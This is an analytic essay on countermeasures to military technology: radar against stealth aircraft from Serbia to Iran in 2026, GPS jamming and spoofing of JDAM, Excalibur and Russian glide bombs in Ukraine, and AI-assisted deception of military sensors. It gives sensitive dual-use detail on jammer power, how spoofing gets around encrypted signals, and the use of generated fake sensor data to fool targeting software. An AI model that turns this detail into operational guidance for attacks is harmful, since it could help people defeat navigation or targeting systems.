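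Big antennas are also hard to move and easy to find. American helicopters opened the 1991 Gulf War by destroying two Iraqi early-warning sites. Radio, television and other transmissions use the same wavelengths, and the added noise makes faint echoes harder to detect. Cadirci also lists poor performance against low-flying aircraft as a weakness, though Kuschel's *VHF/UHF radar Part 1* (2002) reports simulations and measurements in which metre-wave radar detected targets beyond the horizon.

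Claims about "anti-stealth" radar often leave out the difference between detecting an aircraft and guiding a missile to it. In 2016 Russian state media announced that the Sunflower, a portable low-frequency radar with a range of about 300 miles, could detect and track stealth fighters. David Axe wrote in the National Interest that it could almost certainly detect them, but that this was not new, since Russia, China, Iran and the United States had all used such radars for years. He doubted that Sunflower could track an aircraft accurately enough to guide a missile.

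### Turning a warning into a hit

Engineers have proposed several ways to get from one to the other.

The most direct is cueing, in which the low-frequency radar shows a more precise radar where to point. A precise radar normally spreads its energy over a wide stretch of sky. If it concentrates on a hundredth of that stretch, it puts up to a hundred times as much energy on the target, and its range grows by the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. The 36 km radar could then reach about 114 km, though somewhat less in practice. Cadirci writes that Russian long-range missile batteries can work this way, and that newer Russian low-frequency radars are accurate enough to steer a missile most of the way themselves. Cueing has a public combat record, from Serbia, but no such record supports the claim about the newer radars' accuracy.

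Another approach is to network the radars. Several low-frequency radars can locate an aircraft by crossing their ranges, as Fighter Command's filter room did. Receivers far from the transmitter can also pick up the energy that a stealth aircraft deflects. Computing used to be the main obstacle. According to Waypoint, a French experimental radar of the 1970s, with one transmitter and two rings of receivers, needed nearly a week to process two minutes of data. By the mid-1980s a faster computer could almost keep up. Cheap computing has since removed the obstacle, but that doesn't prove such a network could guide missiles while an enemy was bombing and jamming it.

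Passive radar uses existing broadcasts, such as FM radio or television, instead of its own transmitter, much as the Daventry test used the BBC in 1935. The receiver picks up the broadcast directly, and then again after it has bounced off the aircraft. If the second signal arrives a ten-thousandth of a second late, it has travelled 30 km further, and the aircraft must lie somewhere on an ellipse around the transmitter and the receiver. Repeating this with another transmitter gives a second ellipse, and the aircraft is where the two cross.

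Westra, an officer in the US Marine Corps, considered passive radar the most serious threat to stealth. It is cheap, many of the signals it uses have long wavelengths, and it emits nothing for an attacker to home in on. He gave ranges of about 120 km for FM radio and high-definition television and 36 km for digital radio. An attacker could bomb the transmitters instead, but that might mean bombing a city's television stations.

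The best-known demonstration of passive radar against stealth aircraft is limited because the jets were not trying to avoid detection. The German company Hensoldt said that its radar had followed two F-35s, the newest American stealth fighter, for 150 km as they flew home from the Berlin air show in 2018. In peacetime F-35s usually carry reflectors that make them easy to track, and Hensoldt could check its results against the signals that the jets were broadcasting to air traffic control.

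A related type of receiver, such as the Ukrainian Kolchuga, detects signals from the aircraft's own radar and radio. The Kolchuga's makers claim ranges of hundreds of kilometres, but it can't detect an aircraft that transmits nothing, and stealth aircraft have radars whose signals are hard to pick out.

Finally, a missile can carry its own seeker. If an infrared seeker can find a jet's heat from 5 km away, a radar with a 3 km error may be accurate enough to guide the missile within range. A heat seeker or camera gives off no signal, so the aircraft's radar warning receiver won't detect it. But clouds block much of the infrared and visible light these sensors use, and the sensors can search only a small part of the sky, so something else has to aim them.

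### One F-117 over Serbia

On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 using missiles of an early-1960s Soviet design. By most accounts the crew used an old metre-wave radar for warning and switched on the missile-guidance radar only for seconds at a time, too briefly for NATO aircraft to attack it. They fired from about 13 km. The F-117s had flown similar routes on earlier nights, and the jamming aircraft that usually supported them were absent that night.

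Cueing therefore worked once, at short range, with help from NATO's habits. Westra emphasises that the battery had hidden better than the aircraft had.

NATO flew about 38,000 sorties in the campaign and lost two piloted aircraft to Serbian fire, an F-117 and an F-16. About two dozen F-117s took part. If they flew between 500 and 1,000 sorties, their loss rate was 0.1 to 0.2%, compared with the 5% that Bomber Command suffered in the winter of the Berlin raids. Cadirci mentions speculation that Serbian fire badly damaged another F-117, which would double the number of hits but still leave the rate far below Bomber Command's. The United States kept flying the F-117 until 2008.

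### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had low-frequency radars and long-range missiles, and its officials said their defences could counter stealth aircraft. Israel began attacking on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June seven American B-2s dropped 14 very heavy bombs on two nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran's missile batteries did not appear to have detected the B-2s. Iran claimed to have shot down several Israeli F-35s, but it produced no wreckage, and Israel denied losing any.

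All the B-2s returned. How much stealth contributed is much less clear, because Israel had spent nine days destroying Iranian radars and launchers before the B-2s arrived. F-35s also took part in the American strike on Venezuela on 3 January 2026, as Wolfe (2026) mentions in passing in *Pentagon Inspector General Highlights Continuing F-35 Readiness Concerns*, but one short raid is little evidence of how well Venezuela's radars could detect the F-35s.

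The longer test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel started a new campaign against Iran. According to FlightGlobal's *US F-35 makes emergency landing after reportedly taking hostile fire over Iran*, F-35s and B-2s had been flying inside Iranian airspace for three weeks when an F-35 made an emergency landing at an American base on 19 March. It was apparently the first piloted American aircraft hit by enemy fire in flight during the campaign.

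In Washington Examiner's *American F-35 fighter makes emergency landing at US base in Middle East* (2026), a spokesman for US Central Command confirmed that an F-35 had made an emergency landing and said that the pilot was in stable condition, but did not say why the jet had landed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards correctly announced that they had hit the jet but wrongly said that it had very likely crashed, according to *Pentagon Watchdog Confirms F-35 Damaged by ‘Enemy Fire’ Over Iran*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA. In September the Pentagon's inspector general told Congress that "enemy fire" had damaged the aircraft. The report did not name Iran, as a Taiwanese journalist pointed out (林 (2026), in *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損*).

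It is still unclear which sensor found the jet. If the missile followed the engine's heat, low-frequency radar may have contributed only a rough direction, or nothing.

Later Iranian claims are less well supported. Soha's *Iran cung cấp thêm thông tin chi tiết về cuộc chạm trán*, a Vietnamese news report, relays an Iranian broadcaster's account of 31 July, in which air defences locked on to an F-35 and forced it to abandon its mission. American officials acknowledged that Iran fired a missile at an F-35 over the Strait of Hormuz at around that time, but the missile did not come close, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat's *התקרית שהחרידה את הפנטגון*. The same article explains that a launch doesn't prove a radar lock, because the missile crew may have fired blindly into an area where they expected aircraft, used heat sensors and cameras, or acted on a low-frequency radar that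 showed only that something was there.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged. The list has one damaged F-35 and no stealth aircraft shot down. Iran did bring down a non-stealthy F-15E and an A-10 attack jet. In September the speaker of Iran's parliament declared that the era of "hunting down" F-35s and F-15s had begun (Press TV's *‘Live with it’: Era of US F-35s being ‘hunted down’ has begun* (2026)), but the public record does not support him on the F-35.

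The number of F-35 sorties isn't public. Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion* gives nearly 36,000 combat sorties by all types in the main phase, which ended in early April. If F-35s flew one in twenty of them, one damaged aircraft would mean one hit in about 1,800 sorties. That would be an excellent record, but it is hard to compare with those of other types. Commanders sent the F-35s deeper into Iran, which made their job harder, but much of Iran's air defence was already destroyed.

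Of the 81 aircraft, 49 were drones, most of them slow MQ-9s. Iran damaged at least 15 others on the ground, including five aerial refueling tankers. A parked F-35 is as easy to hit as any other parked aircraft, and an F-35 without a tanker can't fly as far. Iran's missiles and drones could therefore counter stealth aircraft without finding them in the air, and they did so more effectively than its radars.

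Iran's air defences were still active in the autumn. On 2 November a crew on Qeshm Island fired at an American aircraft, and an American fighter destroyed the launcher, according to World Israel News' *US destroys Iranian missile launcher after attack on American aircraft* (2026). Officials did not name the type of aircraft that was fired at.

### The Chinese and Russian copies

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | Entered service |
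|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | United States | 1981 | 1983 |
| F-22 | United States | 1997 | 2005 |
| F-35 | United States | 2006 | 2015 |
| Su-57 | Russia | 2010 | 2020 |
| J-20 | China | 2011 | 2017 |
| J-35 family | China | 2012 (prototype) | About 2025 |

China put a stealth fighter into service 34 years after the F-117 and 12 years after the F-22, the closer comparison. Russia took three years longer, although a Soviet physicist had worked out much of the theory. Neither country is known to have a stealth bomber in service, more than thirty years after the first B-2 reached its base.

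The J-20 is the main evidence for the claim that complex weapons resist copying, and in 2018 it was a fair example. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines, and critics pointed to the small wings near the nose, which can add to the radar echo from some angles. China has since fitted its own engines and built the aircraft quickly, with outside estimates now reaching about 300, while the F-22 fleet stopped at 187. Nobody outside the two governments knows how the two aircraft's radar echoes compare, and the J-20 has never been used in combat.

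The Su-57 is easier to judge, because a patent from Sukhoi, its maker, gives an average cross-section of between 0.1 and 1 m². A radar that could detect an ordinary 10 m² fighter at 200 km would detect an aircraft with that cross-section at 63 to 112 km. Estimates for the F-22 are at least a hundred times smaller, but they usually describe the view from the front, where a stealth aircraft reflects least, so the real difference is probably smaller. Russia has built only a few dozen Su-57s. In Ukraine they have mostly fired long-range missiles from a safe distance, and in June 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged one on the ground.

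### Slowly copied, partly countered

China has copied stealth fighters in large numbers, and Russia has copied them in small numbers. Countermeasures have been only partly effective. Radars that can detect stealth aircraft existed before the aircraft did, but detection has rarely led to a hit. The only confirmed hits in 43 years are on an F-117 in 1999 and an F-35 that was damaged in 2026, and the F-35 may have been tracked more by its heat than by radar.

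In 2009 Westra predicted that advances in stealth would bring only small gains until the next counter appeared, and that air superiority over an opponent with passive radar would come only at significant cost. The United States did not suffer significant losses of stealth aircraft against Iran. But Iraq, Serbia and Iran were all much weaker than the countries that make the best radars. China could combine cueing, networks and missiles with good seekers, and protect them with fighters. Stealth aircraft have never faced such a defence, so the record against Iran is a poor guide to how they would do against it.

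Stealth was costly and complex and had a known weak point, so the rule from the theories of copying predicts that rivals would mainly counter it. Russia roughly did so, improving its radars and missiles and building few stealth aircraft. China both countered stealth and copied it, probably because a stealth fighter can approach American tankers and radar aircraft far out over the Pacific, which a radar on the Chinese coast can't do.

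The cost of buying and maintaining stealth aircraft has limited the American fleet at least as much as radar has. The air force planned 132 B-2s but bought only 21, partly because the Cold War ended, and each cost $2.13 billion, including development. According to Cadirci, a B-2 needs about 119 hours of maintenance after each sortie, in a climate-controlled hangar. The F-35 is cheaper, and officers quoted in Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026) praised how little work it needed between flights over Iran. But the same article reports that readiness across the F-35 fleet had fallen to 25%, according to the Government Accountability Office.

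Both sides are now working on stealth aircraft's weakness to long radar waves. In December 2024, two new Chinese combat aircraft without upright tails were seen flying. Leaving out the tails removes some of the parts that resonate with long waves. The United States now has to find other countries' stealth aircraft. Its navy already has a suitable radar on the E-2 Hawkeye, a carrier aircraft that first flew in 1960. The radar uses waves about 75 cm long.

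## 1991 to 2026: satellite-guided weapons and jamming

The F-117s that reached Baghdad in 1991 dropped laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a spot of laser light on the target. Cloud or smoke could hide the spot, so crews sometimes brought their bombs home. The US armed forces wanted a bomb that worked in any weather, so they developed the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that fits onto an ordinary bomb and steers it to a set of coordinates using Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. American aircraft first dropped JDAMs in combat over Yugoslavia in 1999. According to *Jamming JDAM*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the United States has since exported the kits to more than 30 countries.

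For over twenty years, enemies facing these weapons could do little about them. Iraq tried jamming GPS in 2003, and American commanders said they had destroyed six of its jammers, one of them with a GPS-guided bomb. Russia, which has far more jammers and uses them more skillfully, later disrupted the satellite-guided weapons that Western countries gave Ukraine, and Ukraine disrupted Russia's satellite-guided bombs.

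### How a bomb finds its coordinates

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, so the signal takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive from one directly overhead. A receiver with a perfect clock could find its position from three distances. Because receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 m, they use a fourth satellite to correct the clock.

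The bomb also carries an inertial guidance system, a set of sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. A computer starts from the position and speed that the aircraft supplies at release, then adds up every change in motion to estimate where the bomb is. This needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. But small errors accumulate, so the bomb needs satellite signals to keep correcting them.

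An error in measured acceleration produces a position error equal to half the acceleration error multiplied by the square of the time. If a sensor is wrong by 0.006 metres per second squared, less than a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the bomb would be 7.5 m off after 50 seconds, 30 m after 100 seconds and 120 m after 200 seconds. Real weapons have other errors too, but the 30 m matches the US Air Force's figures for JDAM, which Kyiv Post quotes. Half of the bombs should land within 5 m of the target with GPS. Without it, half should land within 30 m if the flight lasts no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft supplied a good starting position.

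The drift gets much worse over longer flights. Ukraine received a winged version, the JDAM-ER, that can glide about 80 km. At 250 metres a second, that glide takes more than five minutes, and a bomb with the same sensor error and no satellite signal would miss by about 300 m. If it lost the signal only for the last 30 km, it would miss by about 43 m.

Ballistic missiles drift as well. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann estimates in *Чи може Україна глушити російські балістичні ракети?* that half of the Iskander missiles Russia builds for export might land as far as 200 m from the target when fired from 300 km on inertial guidance alone. With satellite correction, modern missiles of this kind can land within 5 to 10 m.

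### Why the signal is easy to drown

GPS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. A satellite's beam is about as strong as 500 watts sent out equally in all directions, and it spreads over a huge area as it travels 20,200 km.

A 10-watt jammer 10 km from the bomb has a fiftieth of the satellite's power but is about 2,000 times closer. Radio waves weaken with the square of the distance, so at equal power the jammer's signal would be about 4 million times stronger than the satellite's when it reached the bomb. With a fiftieth of the power, it is still about 80,000 times stronger, or roughly 50 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

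Russia's army also has much larger jammers. RUSI describes the truck-mounted R-330Zh Zhitel, which reportedly transmits 10,000 watts and has a range of up to 30 km. At that distance its signal would still be about ten million times (70 dB) stronger than the satellite's.

Receivers can tolerate some jamming because they are programmed with the pattern each satellite transmits and can pick it out of much stronger noise. If an ordinary receiver keeps working until the jamming is 1,000 times stronger than the signal, which is a rough assumption, the 10-watt jammer could disrupt it from up to 100 km away if the path were clear. A receiver that tolerated 1,000 times more jamming would lose the signal only within about 3 km of the jammer. Most improvements to satellite-guided weapons are meant to provide this kind of gain.

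Spoofing is harder than jamming, because the false signal has to look genuine, but it can do more damage. A jammed bomb relies on its inertial sensors, while a spoofed one may keep steering by a false position. The American military encrypts its GPS signals to make them hard to forge. An electronic warfare expert told RUSI that an attacker can get around this by receiving the encrypted signal, altering it slightly and sending it out again at higher power. British engineers did something similar to German radio beacons in 1940 with Meacon.

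### What a 30-metre miss costs

A jammed bomb still falls somewhere near its target, and how much the miss matters depends on the target's size. A direct hit from a 250 kg bomb destroys a dugout completely, but the dugout may survive if the bomb explodes 30 to 40 m away, according to 24 Kanal's *Російські КАБи стали значно точнішими* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

If misses scatter evenly around the aim point, the chance of landing within a given distance falls as follows:

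| Half of the weapons land within | Chance of landing within 10 m | Chance of landing within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 15 m | 27% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 m | 7% | 85% |
| 200 m | 0.2% | 4% |

Losing GPS cuts JDAM's effectiveness from 94% to 7% against a gun or a dugout, but barely matters against a large ammunition depot. The effect of jamming can therefore depend heavily on the target.

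### Excalibur in Ukraine

Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell guided by GPS and inertial sensors, had looked safe from jamming in its 2014 trials in the Arizona desert. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the Pentagon testing office's report on those trials, gave a median miss of 2.0 m and concluded that the shell met its 10 m accuracy requirement with or without GPS jamming.

Ukrainian crews did well with it at first. A confidential Ukrainian study covered nearly 3,000 shells that they fired from American howitzers around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Kyiv Post's summary of reporting by The New York Times, the share of shells that hit their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August. In the worst case, one shell in 19 hit.

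The cost of each successful strike reportedly rose from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August. Given the hit rates, those figures imply different shell prices, about $165,000 in January and $114,000 in August. If every shell had cost $100,000, each hit would have cost about $180,000 in January and $1.7 million in August. By either estimate, one hit in August cost as much as hundreds of ordinary shells.

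The Washington Post, which first reported the findings in May 2024, included the study's caveat that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that observers didn't see where many of them landed. If observers saw 50 shells land in August and three of them hit, for example, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 17%, which is still far below the earlier 55%.

Jamming was probably the main cause of the fall, but perhaps not the only one. The Ukrainian study attributed the fall to Russian jamming. Kyiv Post pointed out that a shell also misses if its crew enters the wrong coordinates or height for the target, and that the published reports didn't define a hit. Ukrainian officials also found that guided shells from other Western countries became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and they couldn't explain why.

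Accounts also differ on how fast the hit rate fell. Daniel Patt, a former Pentagon research official at the Hudson Institute, told a House subcommittee that 70% of Excalibur shells hit at first and 6% did after six weeks (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). He credited the example to Jack Watling of RUSI. The Ukrainian figures show a fall from 55% over about seven months.

Both accounts could be right if jammers arrived in different places at different times. If the shell's success rate in each of three sectors fell from its peak to 6% in six weeks, with the declines starting two months apart, the average across the front would take five and a half months to fall that far. Either way, the United States had stopped sending Excalibur to Ukraine by the end of 2023, and most Ukrainian gunners had already given it up. They also disliked the slow calculations and programming it needed before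 each shot.

### Bombs and rockets

JDAM-ER reached Ukraine in February 2023, and its hit rate dropped within weeks. According to Ukrainian assessments reported by the Washington Post, bombs missed by 20 m to 1.2 km. Inertial drift could explain the smaller misses but probably not the largest, which suggest spoofing or a poor starting position from the aircraft. A poor starting position is plausible because Ukraine was dropping an American bomb from Soviet-designed jets. Open Source Munitions Portal, which catalogues photographs of weapons, quotes a suggestion that Ukraine fitted a GPS antenna to the pylon holding the bomb because its jets could not supply the data.

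The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems in May. Russia added more jammers over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. It was still above 60% for much of the year. JDAM lost a good part of its accuracy but was still worth using, and Ukraine kept using it.

Accounts conflict on how well GMLRS, the guided rockets that HIMARS launchers fire, work under jamming. One senior Ukrainian officer told the Washington Post that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the war's second year. The government in Kyiv still considered the rockets effective but acknowledged that jamming could make them miss by 15 m or more. Both could be right if the officer was thinking of small targets. A 15 m miss hardly matters at a depot, but another official complained that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water if it is 10 m off. The Ukrainian assessments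 didn't count GMLRS hits, so nobody has published a hit rate to compare with Excalibur's.

The best performer was the GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb, a 110 kg glide bomb that Ukraine first received in November 2023. Nearly 90% of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets. The assessments attributed this to the bomb's small surface, which makes it hard for Russia to detect and intercept. A small surface would help against missiles and guns but doesn't explain why jamming affected the bomb less.

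The same bomb did badly when launched from the ground on a rocket. This version, the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB), was meant to give Ukraine cheap longer-range artillery. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said that one adapted weapon, which experts took to be GLSDB, had failed because of jamming and other tactical and logistical problems. Soldiers fighting for their lives, he said, "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". The contrast suggests that a good launch matters as much as the bomb's guidance, since an aircraft can climb above some of the jamming and release the bomb at a carefully measured position and speed.

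In March 2025, according to The War Zone's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine*, the United States was preparing to send an upgraded batch of the bombs that could better resist jamming. The same month, Euromaidan Press' *Russia just figured out how to jam American and French smart bombs* (2025) relayed a Ukrainian blogger's claim that new Russian jammers could disrupt the GBU-39 and the French Hammer bomb. One blogger's claim is weak evidence, but the Ukrainian officials who spoke to the Washington Post a year earlier had expected their successful weapons to lose effectiveness within about a year.

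Weapons that relied less on satellites held up better against jamming. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile has two ways of navigating without satellites, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map, and the main threat to it was Russian air defence. Ukraine also asked for M26 rockets, an old unguided type that can't be jammed and doesn't need to be accurate because it scatters small bombs over a wide area.

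### Does a new weapon peak for only two weeks?

Patt also told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and that a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing. Journalists and officials have often repeated the two-week figure, but Patt's testimony gave no data for it. He was arguing that the Pentagon should update its software faster, so he had reason to choose striking examples.

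Most of the weapons above stayed effective for longer than two weeks. JDAM comes closest to that figure, with a decline that began within weeks. Excalibur was still hitting more than half the time in January 2023, months after Ukraine received it, and HIMARS had most of a year of celebrated success. The 90% figure for the GBU-39 comes from assessments that ended in April 2024, five months after it arrived. Two weeks may be about right for small drones and radios, which both sides change constantly, but for missiles and bombs it is closer to the shortest time than the typical one.

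A weapon can also remain useful after its peak. JDAM was past its best by the spring of 2023 but still hit more than 60% of the time for much of that year.

### How Russia's glide bombs recovered

Russia has faced the same problem, and its response is better documented than the American one. Its main satellite-guided weapon is the UMPK, a cheap kit much like JDAM-ER that adds wings and guidance to old Soviet bombs, turning them into glide bombs. In 2024 Russian jets were dropping as many as 100 a day from 40 km or more behind the front, out of reach of most Ukrainian air defences.

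Ukraine responded with many jammers. In February 2025 Fighterbomber, an unofficial Telegram channel close to the Russian air force, said that the glide-bomb kit's "golden era" had been short-lived, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian jammers confuse Russia’s glide bombs, ending “golden era” of precision strikes* (2025). The channel had earlier claimed that the bombs landed within 5 m of their targets.

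Russia's counter-countermeasure was a better antenna, the Kometa. It has several elements, and a radio wave reaches each one at a slightly different moment. By delaying one element's copy of the wave and subtracting it from another's, the electronics can cancel any wave from a particular direction. Satellite signals come from other directions and still get through. Each extra jammer takes one more element to cancel, so an antenna with four elements can cancel three jammers, but a fourth will overwhelm it.

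That led to a race between antenna elements and jammers, which the Ukrainian magazine Focus followed in *РЕБ проти КАБ і "Шахедів"* (2025):

| Period | Elements in the antenna | Jammers it can cancel | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | Ukraine grouped more jammers together and beat it |
| 2024 | 8 | 7 | Accuracy rose, then fell sharply in some areas |
| Early 2025 | 12, then 16 | 11, then 15 | Russian pilots were still complaining in February |
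| Late 2025 to 2026 | 16, or two sets of 16 | 15, or up to 31 | Accuracy rose again |

Bigger antennas create difficulties for both sides. The elements have to be several centimetres apart, which limits how many fit on a bomb, and Russia loses an antenna with every bomb it drops. Ukraine can reuse its jammers, but it needs enough of them to cover a front of about 1,000 km. With a site every 10 km, it would need 400 jammers to beat a four-element antenna everywhere and 1,600 to beat a 16-element one. The jammers also have to be far enough apart for the antenna to receive their signals from different directions.

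In December 2026 the Ukrainian journalism site Texty published a study that used bomb craters in satellite images to try to measure whether guidance or jamming was winning. Slovo i Dilo's *Российские УАБы в 2026 году стали значительно точнее и устойчивее к РЭБ* (2026) summarises it. In an image of the area near Selydove from June 2025, the journalists counted 704 craters, of which 285 were outside open fields, mostly in places where troops might shelter. Fields covered about 69% of the area, so bombs falling at random would have left about 218 craters outside them. The bombs landed outside fields only 1.3 times as often as they would have by chance.

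In another sector, near Huliaipole, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5 between May and July 2026. A soldier there told the journalists that in 2024 and 2025 you could go to sleep during a glide-bomb attack, because most of the bombs fell in fields. By 2026 they came at least four at a time and were far more accurate.

The soldier's account doesn't remove one weakness in the comparison, which is that the highest possible ratio depends on the landscape. At Selydove, 31% of the land was outside the fields, so the ratio would have been only 3.2 even if every bomb had hit that land. A ratio of 3.5 is possible only where shelter covers less than 29% of the land. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from comparing different places. The journalists also couldn't know what the Russians were aiming at, and they called their estimate indirect. Still, the 2026 craters closely follow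 the lines of trees, which random misses wouldn't do.

Texty credited the 16-element antennas with the improved accuracy. According to UA.NEWS's *Russian KABs have become more accurate*, Texty's journalists judged that Russia was fitting antennas faster than Ukraine was deploying jammers. They also found that the bombs' accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, which might mean that Ukraine had begun to catch up.

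Ukraine has other ways to slow the Kometa. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, its military intelligence agency identified 37 foreign-made electronic parts in the antenna units in October 2026 and said sanctions were forcing the manufacturer to look for substitutes. Thomas Withington, the electronic warfare analyst who wrote RUSI's article on JDAM, warned that chips are very hard to keep out of Russia once a company has sold them to a third country.

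Ukrainian jamming units also claim to have brought down ballistic missiles. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* reports that one unit, Night Watch, says its Lima system spoofed two of them into the Dnipro river in 2026, when phones in Kyiv gave their location as Peru. Another report credited one Ukrainian project with defeating 58 of 59 Kinzhal missiles. Outsiders can't check these claims because Ukraine doesn't publish how many missiles fail on their own.

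### The American answers

The United States had prepared several answers before the war in Ukraine, and had bought rather few of them.

One was M-code, an encrypted military signal that resists forgery. It also spreads over a wider band of frequencies than the civilian signal, which forces a jammer to spread its power too. But RUSI's expert said a powerful enough jammer could still stop a JDAM from receiving it.

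The US Army has also bought better receivers for its rocket launchers. *US allies rush to refit their big guns with GPS protections* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the Army had bought 376 anti-jamming kits for HIMARS over two years and planned to buy 284 more for its launchers by 2029. The kit gives the launcher an accurate starting position, but it can't help the rocket after launch.

Another response to jamming is to attack the jammer, which is easier to find the more power it transmits. In 2014 the US Air Force signed a $9.8 million contract with SARA to demonstrate seekers that would let JDAMs and Small Diameter Bombs home in on jammers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2014). Ten years later it paid SARA $23.6 million to supply such seekers for Ukraine, as The War Zone's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers* reported. Defense Daily gives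 October 2025 as the expected completion date. Open Source Munitions Portal has a photograph of a JDAM-ER with an extra sensor in its nose, which may be one of these seekers.

No public figures show how well the seekers work. Even a few seekers could help, because a Russian crew that expects an attack may switch off its jammer or move. RAF night fighters with Serrate put German radar operators in a similar position in 1943. Ukraine has had some success with a simpler method, using drones to destroy jammers before firing HIMARS rockets.

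The longer-term answer is to rely less on satellites. Molinelli (2025), in *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test*, describes a new version of Excalibur whose own seeker could find a moving target even when the coordinates were imprecise. The seeker had passed tests of whether it could survive being fired from a gun. The new shell is more complicated, and it was still in development more than two years after the old one failed in Ukraine.

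### When jamming mattered most

Jamming came closest to ending an advantage with Excalibur. The shells cost much more than ordinary ones, and at a 6% hit rate crews had little reason to prefer them. JDAM and GMLRS kept some of their advantage, especially against large targets. The Russian glide bomb lost much of its accuracy for a year or more, then regained at least part of it. Withington told the Kyiv Independent that "any advantage you get is temporary", and the advantage from jamming has been temporary too.

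How much accuracy a weapon lost depended on its flight time, the number of jammers near the target, the quality of the launch and how quickly its maker responded. Ukraine received improved JDAM guidance about three months after the bombs arrived, but a senior official said that Washington never responded to its reports about Excalibur. American defence officials denied that bureaucracy had slowed them.

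Ukraine was also using American weapons without the rest of the American air force. The Washington Post noted that the United States might not have the same difficulties in a conventional war, because it has more advanced aircraft and strong electronic warfare units. American pilots can attack jammers and release bombs under better conditions. This is reason to doubt that Excalibur's 6% would be typical of an American war, though it hasn't been tested against Russia. China may also have learned from Russia's jamming, and a Ukrainian official was sure that Moscow was sharing what it had learned.

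Russia is already working on navigation that jammers can't disrupt. Its drones photograph the Ukrainian landscape almost daily, and a missile with a camera could compare those images with the ground below it. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist known as Flash, expects large numbers of cheap Russian cruise missiles to use this method in 2027. UNN's *Нечувствительные к РЭБ, но зависящие от баз данных* (2026) quotes the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse, who says the camera units cost from a few thousand dollars to about $20,000 each. Russia would still need photographs of the same ground at different times of day.

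## 2019 to 2026: countering AI in sensors and drones

A jammer cannot disrupt the guidance of a missile that steers by comparing the ground with stored photographs, or of a drone whose software recognises a tank. Satellite-guided weapons were vulnerable because they all depended on the same faint signal. AI-guided weapons and sensors may have two similar weaknesses. Many still need a radio link to a human operator, and all of them rely on sensor data, which an enemy can fill with false targets.

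### Hiding with a computer's help

American planners expected computers to help the side that searches. Around the turn of the century, Admiral Bill Owens predicted that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Geist and Blumenthal (2019) quoted him in *Military Deception* and disagreed, because they thought AI might help the side that hides at least as much.

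Their reason is that an army trying to hide can record its own radars, vehicles and radio traffic as often as it likes and knows exactly what each recording shows, which makes the recordings excellent training data. One way to use them is to train a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to tell them from real examples, and each adjusts to the other's results. The method is famous for producing photographs of people who don't exist, but Geist and Blumenthal argue that it could also produce false sensor readings of a missile launcher.

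The searcher has worse data than the hider. It has to combine reports from satellites, drones, intercepted radio and social media into an estimate of how many targets there are and where they are going, and most of the reports are irrelevant or wrong. The software that combines them works fairly well when there is little noise but gets worse quickly as noise increases. Learning to spot fakes takes real examples, which the hider can keep scarce or contaminate by adding fake features to its genuine radio traffic. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner for this kind of deception a "fog of war machine".

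Suppose an army has 10 real launchers and 90 decoys. If the searcher's software flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the decoys, it produces a list of 18 targets, half of them real. If better decoys fool it half the time, the list grows to 54 targets and only one in six is real. The software still finds nine of the ten launchers, but the searcher needs three times as many missiles to destroy them.

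The hider also has to guess what the enemy's software looks for. Decoys use up money and troops, and a deception the enemy sees through is worse than none. The searcher gets better data as a war goes on, because it captures equipment and can check what its missiles hit. The hider's advantage is therefore probably largest on the first day of the war.

Geist and Blumenthal did not expect deception to consistently favour attackers or defenders. They worried that countries would no longer be able to judge who was stronger and would become more nervous as a result.

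### Cheap sensors and the case for the finder

A Foreign Affairs essay that Geist and Blumenthal quote takes the opposing view, that the world is becoming "one giant sensor" and will soon offer nowhere to hide. Ukraine's acoustic network, Zvook, is good evidence for this. The Decoder reports that each listening station costs about $500, identifies drones by their sound up to 4.8 km away, and passes on the result within 12 seconds, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. A circle of that radius covers about 72 square kilometres, so the network would need at least 280 stations, costing about $140,000, to cover its 20,000 square kilometres. Even with three times as many stations to allow for overlap, it would cost much less than one guided missile for a Patriot battery.

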